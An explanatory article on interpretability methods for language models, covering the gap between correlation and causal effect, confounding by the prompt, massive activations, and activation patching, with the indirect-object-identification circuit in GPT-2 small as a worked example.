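# Estimating the causal effects of model components when correlation and effect disagree

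## Components, interventions and correlations in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Interpretability researchers study how the network computes these probabilities, and they often ask whether some part of it causes a behaviour, such as choosing one name over another or refusing a request. They can record the part's activity on many prompts and measure how it correlates with the behaviour, or they can change the activity and measure the effect on the output. The correlation and the effect do not always agree.

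The difference matters in practice. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out that when a model refuses a request, the refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity or on something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Refusal based on toxicity itself is far more likely to generalize safely to new requests. If toxic requests usually mention such groups, the model's ordinary activity may look much the same in both cases.

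Here, a component is any part of a network on which a researcher can intervene. It can range from a single neuron to a whole layer, and it can also be a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Mueller and colleagues note that directions take more work than neurons because a researcher needs an extra tool, such as a trained classifier, to find them.

### How a transformer adds up its answer

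Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process using the idea of a residual stream, which it takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream is a running sum of vectors at each position in the text. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

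Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) are the two kinds of component that add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for its own position and every earlier one, reads the streams there in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, which gives the neuron activations. A second matrix turns these activations into a vector, which the MLP adds to the stream.

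After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and matrix multiplication is linear, each logit is a sum as well:

logit of a token = share of the last token's own embedding + shares of all attention heads + shares of all MLPs

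GPT-2 small, the model behind much of the evidence on this subject, rescales the final vector just before the last multiplication, so the shares in the decomposition are exact only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed. The decomposition also captures only what a component adds to the logits directly. What an early head writes into the stream becomes input for all the later layers and can change what they write, so a head with a negligible share in the sum may still have a large effect on the logits.

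A logit has no meaning on its own, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often measure a logit difference, the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right token's probability to the wrong token's. When the difference is zero, the two tokens are equally likely, and each increase of one unit multiplies this ratio by about 2.7.

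### A worked case in GPT-2 small

A competent reader would continue the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, made this indirect object identification (IOI) task a test case for interpretability. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and gave them to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The simple rule of picking the name that has occurred only once solves the task.

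Across 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference between the right and the wrong name was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This measure is lenient because it compares only the two names; the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. The task in *Interpretability in the Wild* is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of roughly 80% for GPT-2 small, probably because it also counts a prompt as a failure when a third token beats both names.

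Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components that together carry it out. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. The table starts with the heads closest to the output and works back towards the prompt.

| Heads | Role in the IOI task |
| --- | --- |
| Name movers | At the last position, attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to |
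| Backup name movers | Normally contribute little, and take over when a researcher disables the name movers |
| Negative name movers | Attend as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass on information about the repeated name ("John", the subject), which turns the name movers' attention away from it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
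| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by a different route, attending to the token just after the first "John" |
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, where the induction heads pick it up |

The sum of direct shares can mislead because some heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, affect the answer mostly by changing where the later name mover heads attend. The model keeps 87% of its logit difference when all heads outside the circuit are disabled. However, Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs closely, and they report that the model fails the task completely when every MLP after the first layer is disabled.

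Part of their evidence was correlational. Over 500 prompts, for instance, the more a name mover head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This helps explain what the head does with a name it attends to, but doesn't show whether the model's answer would change without the head. To find that out, they had to interfere with the computation.

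### Observing a value and setting it

Let M be the activity of a component on a given prompt, for simplicity a single number such as a neuron's activation, and let Y be the logit difference. Two averages of Y look alike on paper:

E[Y | M = m] and E[Y | do(M = m)]

To estimate E[Y | M = m], a researcher runs the model on many prompts, keeps those on which M was m, and averages Y over them. To estimate E[Y | do(M = m)], she keeps all the prompts, overwrites M with m in every run, lets the model recompute everything that comes later, and averages Y. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) to mark that someone has set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the medical examples of inferring a disease from a symptom, which is a question about observation, and asking whether an aspirin will cure a headache, which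 is a question about intervention.

Causal inference can represent the world as a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes. An intervention on a variable M replaces the equation for M with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a review of the statistical frameworks, warn that real systems may break this last condition, because giving patients a treatment can change how they behave or how they report their symptoms. In a neural network the condition holds by construction, since the intervention leaves the weights unchanged, although later layers may receive a combination of inputs that no ordinary prompt would have produced.

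In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes it. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. That result does not establish that the refusal mechanism has been found or that the effect extends to new kinds of attack.

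### Two outcomes for the same prompt

Statisticians often define a causal effect using potential outcomes. For a job-training programme, Yᵢ(1) is person i's employment outcome if they take part, and Yᵢ(0) is their outcome if they do not. The effect of the programme on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two outcomes happens. The statistician Paul Holland named this obstacle the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can still learn the average of the individual effects by comparing groups. Wang, Richardson and Robins call this average the average causal effect, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) uses the other common name, average treatment effect (ATE).

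For a component of a language model the units are prompts and the treatment is the state of the component. Given n prompts and two states, m₁ and m₀,

ATE = (1/n) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(m₁) − Yᵢ(m₀)]

which is an estimate of E[Y | do(M = m₁)] − E[Y | do(M = m₀)]. One of the states is often whatever value the model itself computed, which varies from prompt to prompt, and the other a replacement. An ATE is meaningless until one has named both states and the set of prompts. Epidemiologists know a similar trap in the question of how obesity affects heart disease, which Wang, Richardson and Robins cite as the classic case of an ill-defined treatment. "The effect of removing head 9.9" (a name mover; the numbers give layer and head, counted from zero) is underspecified in the same way, because one can remove a head by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on some other prompt, and each choice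 defines a different quantity.

Holland's problem disappears in a language model. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that a model can be run on the same sentence under any intervention. A researcher runs the prompt once with the model unchanged and once with the component altered, then takes the difference between the outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the situation as almost the opposite of causal analysis elsewhere: the causal model is known down to each parameter and experiments are quick, but there are an enormous number of parameters and they have no obvious meaning.

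Wang, Richardson and Robins repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. On average, heads is no worse a call than tails, so the average effect of the choice is zero, but for this toss, calling tails would have won you $10,000. A researcher cannot go back and check what a different choice would have done for a coin toss or a patient, but can rerun a network on the same input with a component changed.

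Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They hold that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt, under an intervention nobody carried out, remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two runs allow a comparison between the two values actually tried, but they do not establish what would have happened "if the model had not noticed the repeated name", because many different changes to the activations might fit that description. This caution seems right for claims about concepts and mechanisms, but it does not affect the ATE as defined above.

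### The prompt as a common cause

Estimates of effects from recorded activity alone can be wrong because of confounding, so the small effort of intervening is still worthwhile. In the job-training example, motivated people are more likely both to enrol and to find work anyway, so participants can do better than non-participants even if the programme is useless. The simple comparison averages outcomes over two different populations, the people who enrolled and the people who did not, while the ATE compares outcomes with and without the programme over the same population.

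In a language model, the prompt is a confounder like motivation, and it confounds every component at once. Vig and colleagues describe the network as a causal graph in which the input is an ancestor of every node and the output is a descendant. Anything in the prompt that affects the answer can also affect the activity of components that don't affect the answer.

Suppose a neuron has the value 1 whenever an IOI sentence is set in a store and 0 otherwise, and that half the sentences are set in stores. Suppose also that the mean logit difference is 4.5 on store sentences and 2.5 on the others because of other components, and that nothing later in the model depends on this neuron. Then E[Y | M = 1] − E[Y | M = 0] is 2, a large gap on this scale. But the mean is 3.5 whether we set the neuron to 1 or to 0 on every prompt, so the ATE is zero. Collecting more prompts of the same kind would only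 give a more precise estimate of the spurious gap.

Medical researchers who cannot run a trial deal with confounding by comparing similar people, such as motivated participants with motivated non-participants. This requires each group of similar people to include both participants and non-participants. A network run on ordinary prompts cannot meet this requirement, because the prompt fixes the value of every component, so M does not vary among runs on the same prompt. Researchers can match prompts on coarser features, such as the template or the names, but the comparison is then only as good as their list of relevant features. Looking only inside the network does not remove confounding either. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a layer's activations predict refusal, earlier layers may encode some other concept that causes both the activations and the refusal.

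The same weakness affects probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but Vig and colleagues note that this may be a coincidence and the model may not use the information.

Intervening breaks the link between the prompt and the component, because the researcher now sets the component's value. Even so, the intervention is not always the better guide when it disagrees with a correlation. An ATE depends on the replacement value and the prompts, and the backup name movers suggest that a model may respond to the loss of a component in ways that hide what the component was doing. Disagreements arise in practice because the two kinds of score draw on different information. For example, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons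 once by how much their activity reveals about a prompt's category and once by how far the probability of the right answer falls when they are set to zero. Only the second ranking uses the model's output. When a component's correlation with a behaviour and its measured effect disagree, a researcher has to decide which to believe, and for which claims.

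## How a component can have an effect without a correlation

The neuron that responded to stores correlated with the logit difference but had no effect on it. The reverse also happens, when a component affects the output even though its recorded activity has little or no correlation with it. A model with two terms can show how.

### A component and its bypass

Let M again be the activity of a component and Y the logit difference. Call B the bypass: everything that reaches the output by routes that do not pass through the component. Suppose the two contributions simply add up:

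Y = βM + γB

If a researcher overwrites M with a value one unit higher, Y rises by β. B does not change, because none of its routes pass through M. So β is the component's effect per unit of activity.

A researcher who only records M and Y would fit a straight line to the points. The slope of the best-fitting line is Cov(M, Y)/Var(M), where the variance measures how much M varies from prompt to prompt and the covariance measures how far M and Y rise and fall together. Putting βM + γB in place of Y gives Cov(M, Y) = β Var(M) + γ Cov(M, B), and therefore

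slope = β + γ Cov(M, B) / Var(M)

The second term is the error. It is zero if the bypass does not affect the output or does not covary with M. Neither condition is likely to hold in a language model, where the same prompt drives both the bypass and M.

The choice of prompts can also create a covariance. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, uses the example of a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but they correlate negatively among the occasions when the alarm rings. Suppose that M and B are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and that Y = M + B. Over all prompts, the slope of Y on M is 1, which is the true effect. If the researcher discards the prompts where Y is 0, perhaps because the model "fails" on them, M and B have a correlation of −0.5 among the remaining prompts, and the slope drops to 0.5.

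### When the bypass cancels the component

Let X be some feature of the prompt, with variance 1. The component responds to X and also to a second, unrelated feature u with variance 0.25, so that M = X + u. The bypass responds to X in the opposite direction, B = −2.5X, and the output is Y = 2M + B. Then

Var(M) = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25

Cov(M, B) = −2.5

slope = 2 − 2.5/1.25 = 0

The covariance of M and Y is exactly 0, yet raising M by 1 raises Y by 2 on every prompt. When M is high, X is usually high too, and on average the bypass then lowers Y by as much as the component raises it. The effect is large relative to the standard deviation of Y, which is only about 1.1. If X and u follow normal distributions, M and Y are statistically independent, so other measures of association would detect no relationship either.

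The example violates faithfulness, an assumption used in causal inference. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, defines it as the requirement that every independence in the data follow from the structure of the causal graph. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarizes it with the slogan "no causation without correlation". Many methods that infer causes from recorded data rely on faithfulness because they treat a missing correlation as a sign that there is no causation.

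The standard example comes from Hesslow (1976), and *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) repeats it. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two influences cancel, taking the pill and getting thrombosis are uncorrelated. Both influences start with the pill, so a randomized trial that measured only thrombosis would also find no overall effect. In the example with M and B, the opposing influence comes from the prompt and bypasses M, so intervening on M reveals its effect. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) has a case closer to the M and B example, in which the outcome is Y = 2A − 2U + 4C plus noise and U is unrecorded. After adjustment for C, the association between A and Y is exactly zero, although the effect of A is 2.

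An obvious objection is that exact cancellation would be a very unlikely coincidence. In the example, it happens only if Var(u) is exactly 0.25. Kennaway states the objection formally. If a system's parameters come from any reasonable continuous distribution, exact cancellation has probability zero.

But a researcher can miss an effect even when the cancellation isn't exact. Any value of Var(u) between 0.2 and 0.3 keeps the correlation between M and Y below 0.1 in absolute value, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a modest sample of prompts. Statisticians have responded with stricter versions of the assumption. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes one that requires the correlation between any two connected variables to exceed a fixed threshold, because an estimate from a finite sample always differs somewhat from the true value.

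The objection also treats the parameters as if they were drawn at random. Kennaway's counterexamples are control systems such as thermostats, which exist to cancel disturbances. He simulated a controller whose output O acts on a quantity P to hold it steady against a disturbance D. The correlation between O and P was 0.002, although each acts directly on the other, while the correlation between O and D was −0.999, although D influences O only through P. Small changes to the parameters do not remove this pattern. A transformer has no feedback loop within a single pass from prompt to logits, so it is not a control system in Kennaway's sense. But training adjusts all the weights together to reduce one error, so it would be unsurprising if some components ended up offsetting others. The evidence on opposing components bears on whether real attention heads do this.

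Failures of faithfulness are less damaging in the study of a network than in epidemiology, because the researcher already knows the network's causal graph and can measure the strength of a connection by intervening. The assumption matters again when she wants to draw conclusions about the world outside the model. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies when changing an input feature and seeing the model's prediction change shows that the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. Its theorems assume faithfulness. If a model has learned that drownings rise with ice cream sales, changing the sales figure will change its prediction, which shows how the model behaves but not whether ice cream sales cause drownings.

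### When the component hardly varies

Now suppose that M does not covary with the bypass at all. The slope is then β, as it should be, but the correlation can still be tiny. With σ for standard deviation,

r = βσ_M / σ_Y

Suppose β = 2, σ_M = 0.05, σ_Y = 1, and the mean of M is 5. Then r = 0.1, and the component accounts for 1% of the variance of Y, but setting M to 0 lowers Y by 10 on average, or ten standard deviations. The correlation reflects only how M varies around its mean, and most of this component's contribution to Y comes from the mean itself.

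The researcher could in principle use the slope instead of the correlation, but M varies so little that she would need many prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the slope is about 2, as large as the slope itself, and reducing it to 0.5 takes about 1,600 prompts. Even a precise slope would describe only the narrow range of values that M takes on ordinary prompts. The value 0 is 100 standard deviations from the mean, and she would have to assume that the straight line continues that far.

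*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) cites a 2003 proposal by Zhang and Spirtes to require that, in linear models, the correlation be at least k times the effect per unit. The cancelling example violates this requirement for every positive k, and the low-variance example satisfies it only if k is 0.05 or less. To choose k, a researcher would already have to know how weak a correlation an influential component can have, which is roughly what she is trying to find out.

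### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case, in which a handful of individual numbers in the residual stream are enormous. The paper calls a number a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers in the stream at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. These occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions.

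Massive activations also vary little for their size. Over 100 sequences of text, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, or about 5.5% of the mean. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1.1% of the mean. Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their means gave an accuracy of 68.94%. Setting an equal number of median-sized activations to zero did not lower accuracy.

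Replacing the component with its mean removes its variation but keeps its level, and the model works as before. Replacing it with zero removes both, and the model stops working. A correlational study could have used only the variation, which contributes almost nothing in this case.

The finding does not hold for every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The table gives some of their results on a set of Wikipedia articles as perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text.

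| Model | No intervention | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, setting the massive activations to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.2. So huge, nearly constant activations can be essential in one model but not in another. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell the two kinds apart, but they noticed a weak pattern in which removing the activations tends to be harmful when they shoot up within the first few layers. One possible reason is that when activations build up gradually, later layers can restore them after a single deletion. If so, some of the small changes in perplexity understate the activations' effect.

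A component's measured effect also depends on the choice of outcome. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) connects massive activations to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Zeroing the three columns of the attention weights that act on the massive coordinates reduced the sink at the first token, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect. The comparison with Owen and colleagues is loose because the interventions differ, but these coordinates seem able to shape attention in GPT-2 without much affecting how well it predicts text.

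*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single trigger. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is input number 894 of one early MLP. When Mao and colleagues fed this MLP random numbers, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest number to position 894, but not if they moved it to other positions. They report such a trigger in all six models they examined. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the middle layers then carry the activations along almost unchanged. In these layers, the affected tokens have nearly the same representation whatever the text, and this representation works like an extra set of fixed parameters. One or a few late blocks then remove the activations by adding numbers of similar size and opposite sign. This is a learned cancellation in a real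 network, although it cancels values in the residual stream and not necessarily effects on the output.

The phenomenon also occurs in newer architectures. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that replace most of the usual attention layers with a kind that takes less compute. In six such models, they set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero before each remaining full-attention layer. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. The models lost 5% of their original score on a test of physical common sense and 88% on one that requires retrieving a detail from a long text. In two of the models, the researchers also tried zeroing four random coordinates instead, and performance stayed near normal.

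Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that other design choices suppress massive activations without making a language model worse at predicting text. The large effects occur in trained models whose other weights have adapted to these activations, so the effects don't show that a language model needs massive activations to work.

### A curved response

A linear correlation can also miss a component's effect when the output depends on the component nonlinearly. Suppose the output is Y = M², where the component's value M is distributed symmetrically around zero. Large positive and large negative values of M both produce high values of Y, so Cov(M, Y) = 0. Changing M from 0 to 2 raises Y by 4, but changing it from −2 to 2 leaves Y the same, so the measured effect depends on which two values of M the researcher compares.

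This case is easier to fix than the others because the recordings show that Y depends on M. A plot of Y against M would show a parabola. Kennaway makes the same point about a voltage and a current that trace out a circle. Their correlation is zero, but a more general measure such as mutual information would reveal the connection. A different problem is that the effect of M can change sign from prompt to prompt, in which case even the average of the measured effects can be zero.

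Squares occur in real networks. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which compute two weighted sums of the same input, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply the results. If the two sums are nearly proportional and the function barely changes its input, the product is close to a square. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use this approximation to explain massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B. Mao and colleagues found that it holds in only one of their six models. They also derive a squared response for very large inputs, but in their account the function shuts off part of the MLP depending on the input's sign, so the response is not symmetric like the curve in the example.

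### Perfect correlation and no effect

The slope formula also covers the opposite error, a correlation without an effect, as with the store neuron. Let β = 0, M = X, B = X and γ = 3. M and Y then have a correlation of 1 and a slope of 3, but no intervention on M changes Y. A researcher who ranked components by correlation would put M at the top.

A shared cause can also lie outside the prompt, for example in the course of training. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report that the growth of massive activations during training closely tracks a model's accuracy on inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. Many other things change during training, so we cannot conclude from the matching curves alone that one causes the other. Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a mechanism, in which the activations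 push the model's internal representations away from boundaries where its response changes abruptly, and their case depends more on this argument than on the curves.

### Why adjustment rarely rescues observation

Since the trouble comes from what M and the bypass have in common, one might try to hold the common part fixed. The standard tool is Pearl's back-door formula. If X stands for all the common causes,

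E[Y | do(M = m)] = Σₓ E[Y | M = m, X = x] P(X = x)

In words, a researcher groups the prompts by their value of X, averages Y within each group using only the prompts on which M was m, and then averages the results, weighting each group by its size. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) states that, for this method, X must include every confounder and every combination of values must have a positive probability. The second condition is called positivity. In the job-training example, it means that each group of similar people must include both participants and non-participants.

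In a network, the two conditions conflict. X is sure to include every confounder only if it is the whole prompt, but the prompt fixes M, because a network has no randomness inside it, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes. Positivity therefore fails. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic and stochastic forms of the condition. A gap that arises by chance may close as the sample grows, but this one is deterministic, so more data will not close it. Picking the next word at random, as chatbots usually do, does not restore positivity, because the random choice comes after the logits are computed.

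The researcher can hold less than the whole prompt fixed. If W is what she holds fixed, and the relations are linear as before, the slope among prompts with the same W is

β + γ Cov(M, B | W) / Var(M | W)

Adjusting for W works when, once W is fixed, M still varies but no longer covaries with the bypass. In the cancelling example, where the true effect is 2, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of W.

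| Held fixed | Remaining variance of M | Remaining covariance of M and B | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.25 | −2.5 | 0 |
| u | 1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| X | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| X and u | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Holding X fixed gives the right answer. Holding u fixed makes the estimate worse, and now gives it the wrong sign, because it removes variation in M that was unrelated to the bypass. So controlling for more prompt features is not always safer. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes double machine learning, a general method that follows the same logic. It predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the confounders, then relates the unpredicted part of the treatment to the unpredicted part of the outcome. The method can handle many confounders, but it fails if they predict the treatment perfectly, because no variation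 in the treatment is left to relate to the outcome.

A researcher might adjust for part of the bypass by recording a few other components and comparing prompts on which their activity was similar. This works if the rest of the bypass is unrelated to M among those prompts. That assumption can be reasonable in a controlled set such as the IOI prompts, where she knows which features vary and can compare sentences within one template. The adjustment fails if she records too much. For example, the residual stream entering a component's layer, taken at every position the component reads, determines M as completely as the prompt does.

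She could also use u to estimate the effect. If u is a feature that she assigned at random when writing the prompts, and it affects the output only through the component, then the effect is Cov(u, Y)/Cov(u, M), which is 0.5/0.25 = 2 in the example. Fokoué also lists this method, which is called instrumental variables. But the assumption that u affects the output in no other way is a causal claim. The direct way to check it is to change u while holding M fixed, and a researcher who can do that could instead change M and measure its effect.

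## Activation patching and ablation, step by step

To overwrite a component's activation, a researcher needs a value to put in its place. In activation patching, she takes the value from a second run of the same model on a matched prompt. On the clean prompt, the model shows the behaviour she is studying. The corrupted prompt is as similar as possible, except for a change that removes the behaviour. For the IOI task, a pair might look like this:

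- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"

The corrupted sentence repeats no name and mentions neither John nor Mary, so it contains no information that favors "Mary" over "John" as the next word.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model:

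1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations of the components of interest.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored clean one. Let the model recompute everything that comes later, and record the output.

This version is called denoising because it puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. In noising, the researcher stores the activations of the corrupted run and puts one of them into the clean run. In both versions, she repeats the last step for every component, so a sweep over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts.

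She then compares the outputs, usually by their logit differences (LD). The size of a change depends on how far apart the two prompts were to begin with, so Zhang and Nanda divide by that distance:

normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. For noising, the numerator becomes LD clean − LD patched, and 1 means the patch removed the whole difference.

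A patch can score between 0 and 1 without restoring anything. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the roles, so that Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer, the logit difference goes from x on the clean prompt to about −x on the corrupted one. A patch that only removed the model's preference between the names would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5. This problem does not arise when the corrupted prompt uses three new names, because the logit difference then starts near 0.

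### One head in both directions

Head 9.9 is one of the name movers, the heads that raise the logit of "Mary". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts like the one above. Denoising the head raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average, and noising it lowered the difference by 0.294.

Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 on their IOI prompts, which gives a rough scale for the clean value. The corrupted logit difference should average about 0, since the two names are random and neither appears in the corrupted prompt.

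| Direction | LD before the patch | LD after the patch | Normalised effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising | about 0 | about 2.6 | about 0.72 |
| Noising | about 3.6 | about 3.3 | about 0.08 |

In the denoising run, the input is the prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol, but head 9.9's output is replaced with the vector it computed when attending to "Mary". This replacement alone recovers nearly three quarters of the logit difference. In the noising run, the input is the prompt about John and Mary, but the head's output is replaced with a vector unrelated to either name, and the logit difference in favor of "Mary" falls only slightly. The same head, on the same prompts, appears to have a large effect in denoising and a small one in noising because the rest of the model is in a different state in the two runs.

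Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. However, denoising one component can restore the behaviour even when the circuit also needs other components. The paper's example is a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its stored activation already reflects the information the head copied in the clean run. Similarly, the clean output of head 9.9 depends on the S-inhibition heads, which directed its attention to "Mary" in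 the clean run.

### What to put in the component's place

A researcher can also take the replacement from somewhere other than a matched prompt. Each choice gives her the answer to a different question.

| Replacement | What a change in the output shows |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | The model uses something the component writes, possibly only its constant part |
| Mean over a dataset | The model uses the way the component departs from its average |
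| Value from a randomly drawn text | The model uses something specific to this prompt |
| Value from a matched corrupted prompt | The model uses the component's information about the detail that differs between the prompts |
| Clean value, after Gaussian noise on the words' embeddings | The component carries enough information to restore what the noise destroyed |

The method in the last row differs from the others because it adds noise to the prompt instead of the component. The researcher adds random numbers to the vectors of the key words, which corrupts the whole run, and then restores one component at a time. This method is a form of denoising that needs no second prompt.

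Replacing an activation with zero can have a very different effect from replacing it with its mean, as it did for the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. But the component may never produce the mean on a real prompt either. It does produce the value taken from a corrupted prompt, though that value may still be inconsistent with the other activations in the run.

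Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched prompts mainly because researchers can use them to ask a more precise question. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to detect that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark, and that a location should come next. Zeroing a component can disrupt any of these. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and a patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" could identify the components that select which attribute of the landmark to recall.

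The drawback is that patching can't detect components that behave alike on both prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching won't reveal the components that make the model answer with a country, even if it relies on them heavily. A null result therefore shows only that a component does not carry the chosen difference in a way that affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to use narrow differences when exploring a model, and a wide range of differences to confirm a circuit once they have a hypothesis about it.

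Sometimes the data already come in pairs. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers. Reward models are trained on answers that people have compared, so a preferred answer can serve as the clean input and a rejected one as the corrupted input. For cases without a pair, the library also offers zero ablation, with a warning that zeroing produces activations unlike those of any normal run.

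### The 2023 comparison of metrics and corruption methods

By 2023, researchers were using many combinations of corruption method and metric, and they had little agreement on which to prefer. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results depended on these choices. They compared Gaussian noise with what they call symmetric token replacement, which swaps key words for similar ones so that the corrupted prompt is as natural as the clean one. They patched only in the denoising direction, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

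In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Meng and colleagues had argued in 2022, from experiments with Gaussian noise, that early and middle MLP layers recall these facts at the last token of the subject. On 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak in the effect around layer 16 when they used noise and restored five neighbouring MLPs at once. The peak hardly stood out when they used token replacement instead. It was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement across the different numbers of layers they restored. They did not conclude that the noise results were illusory, and token replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

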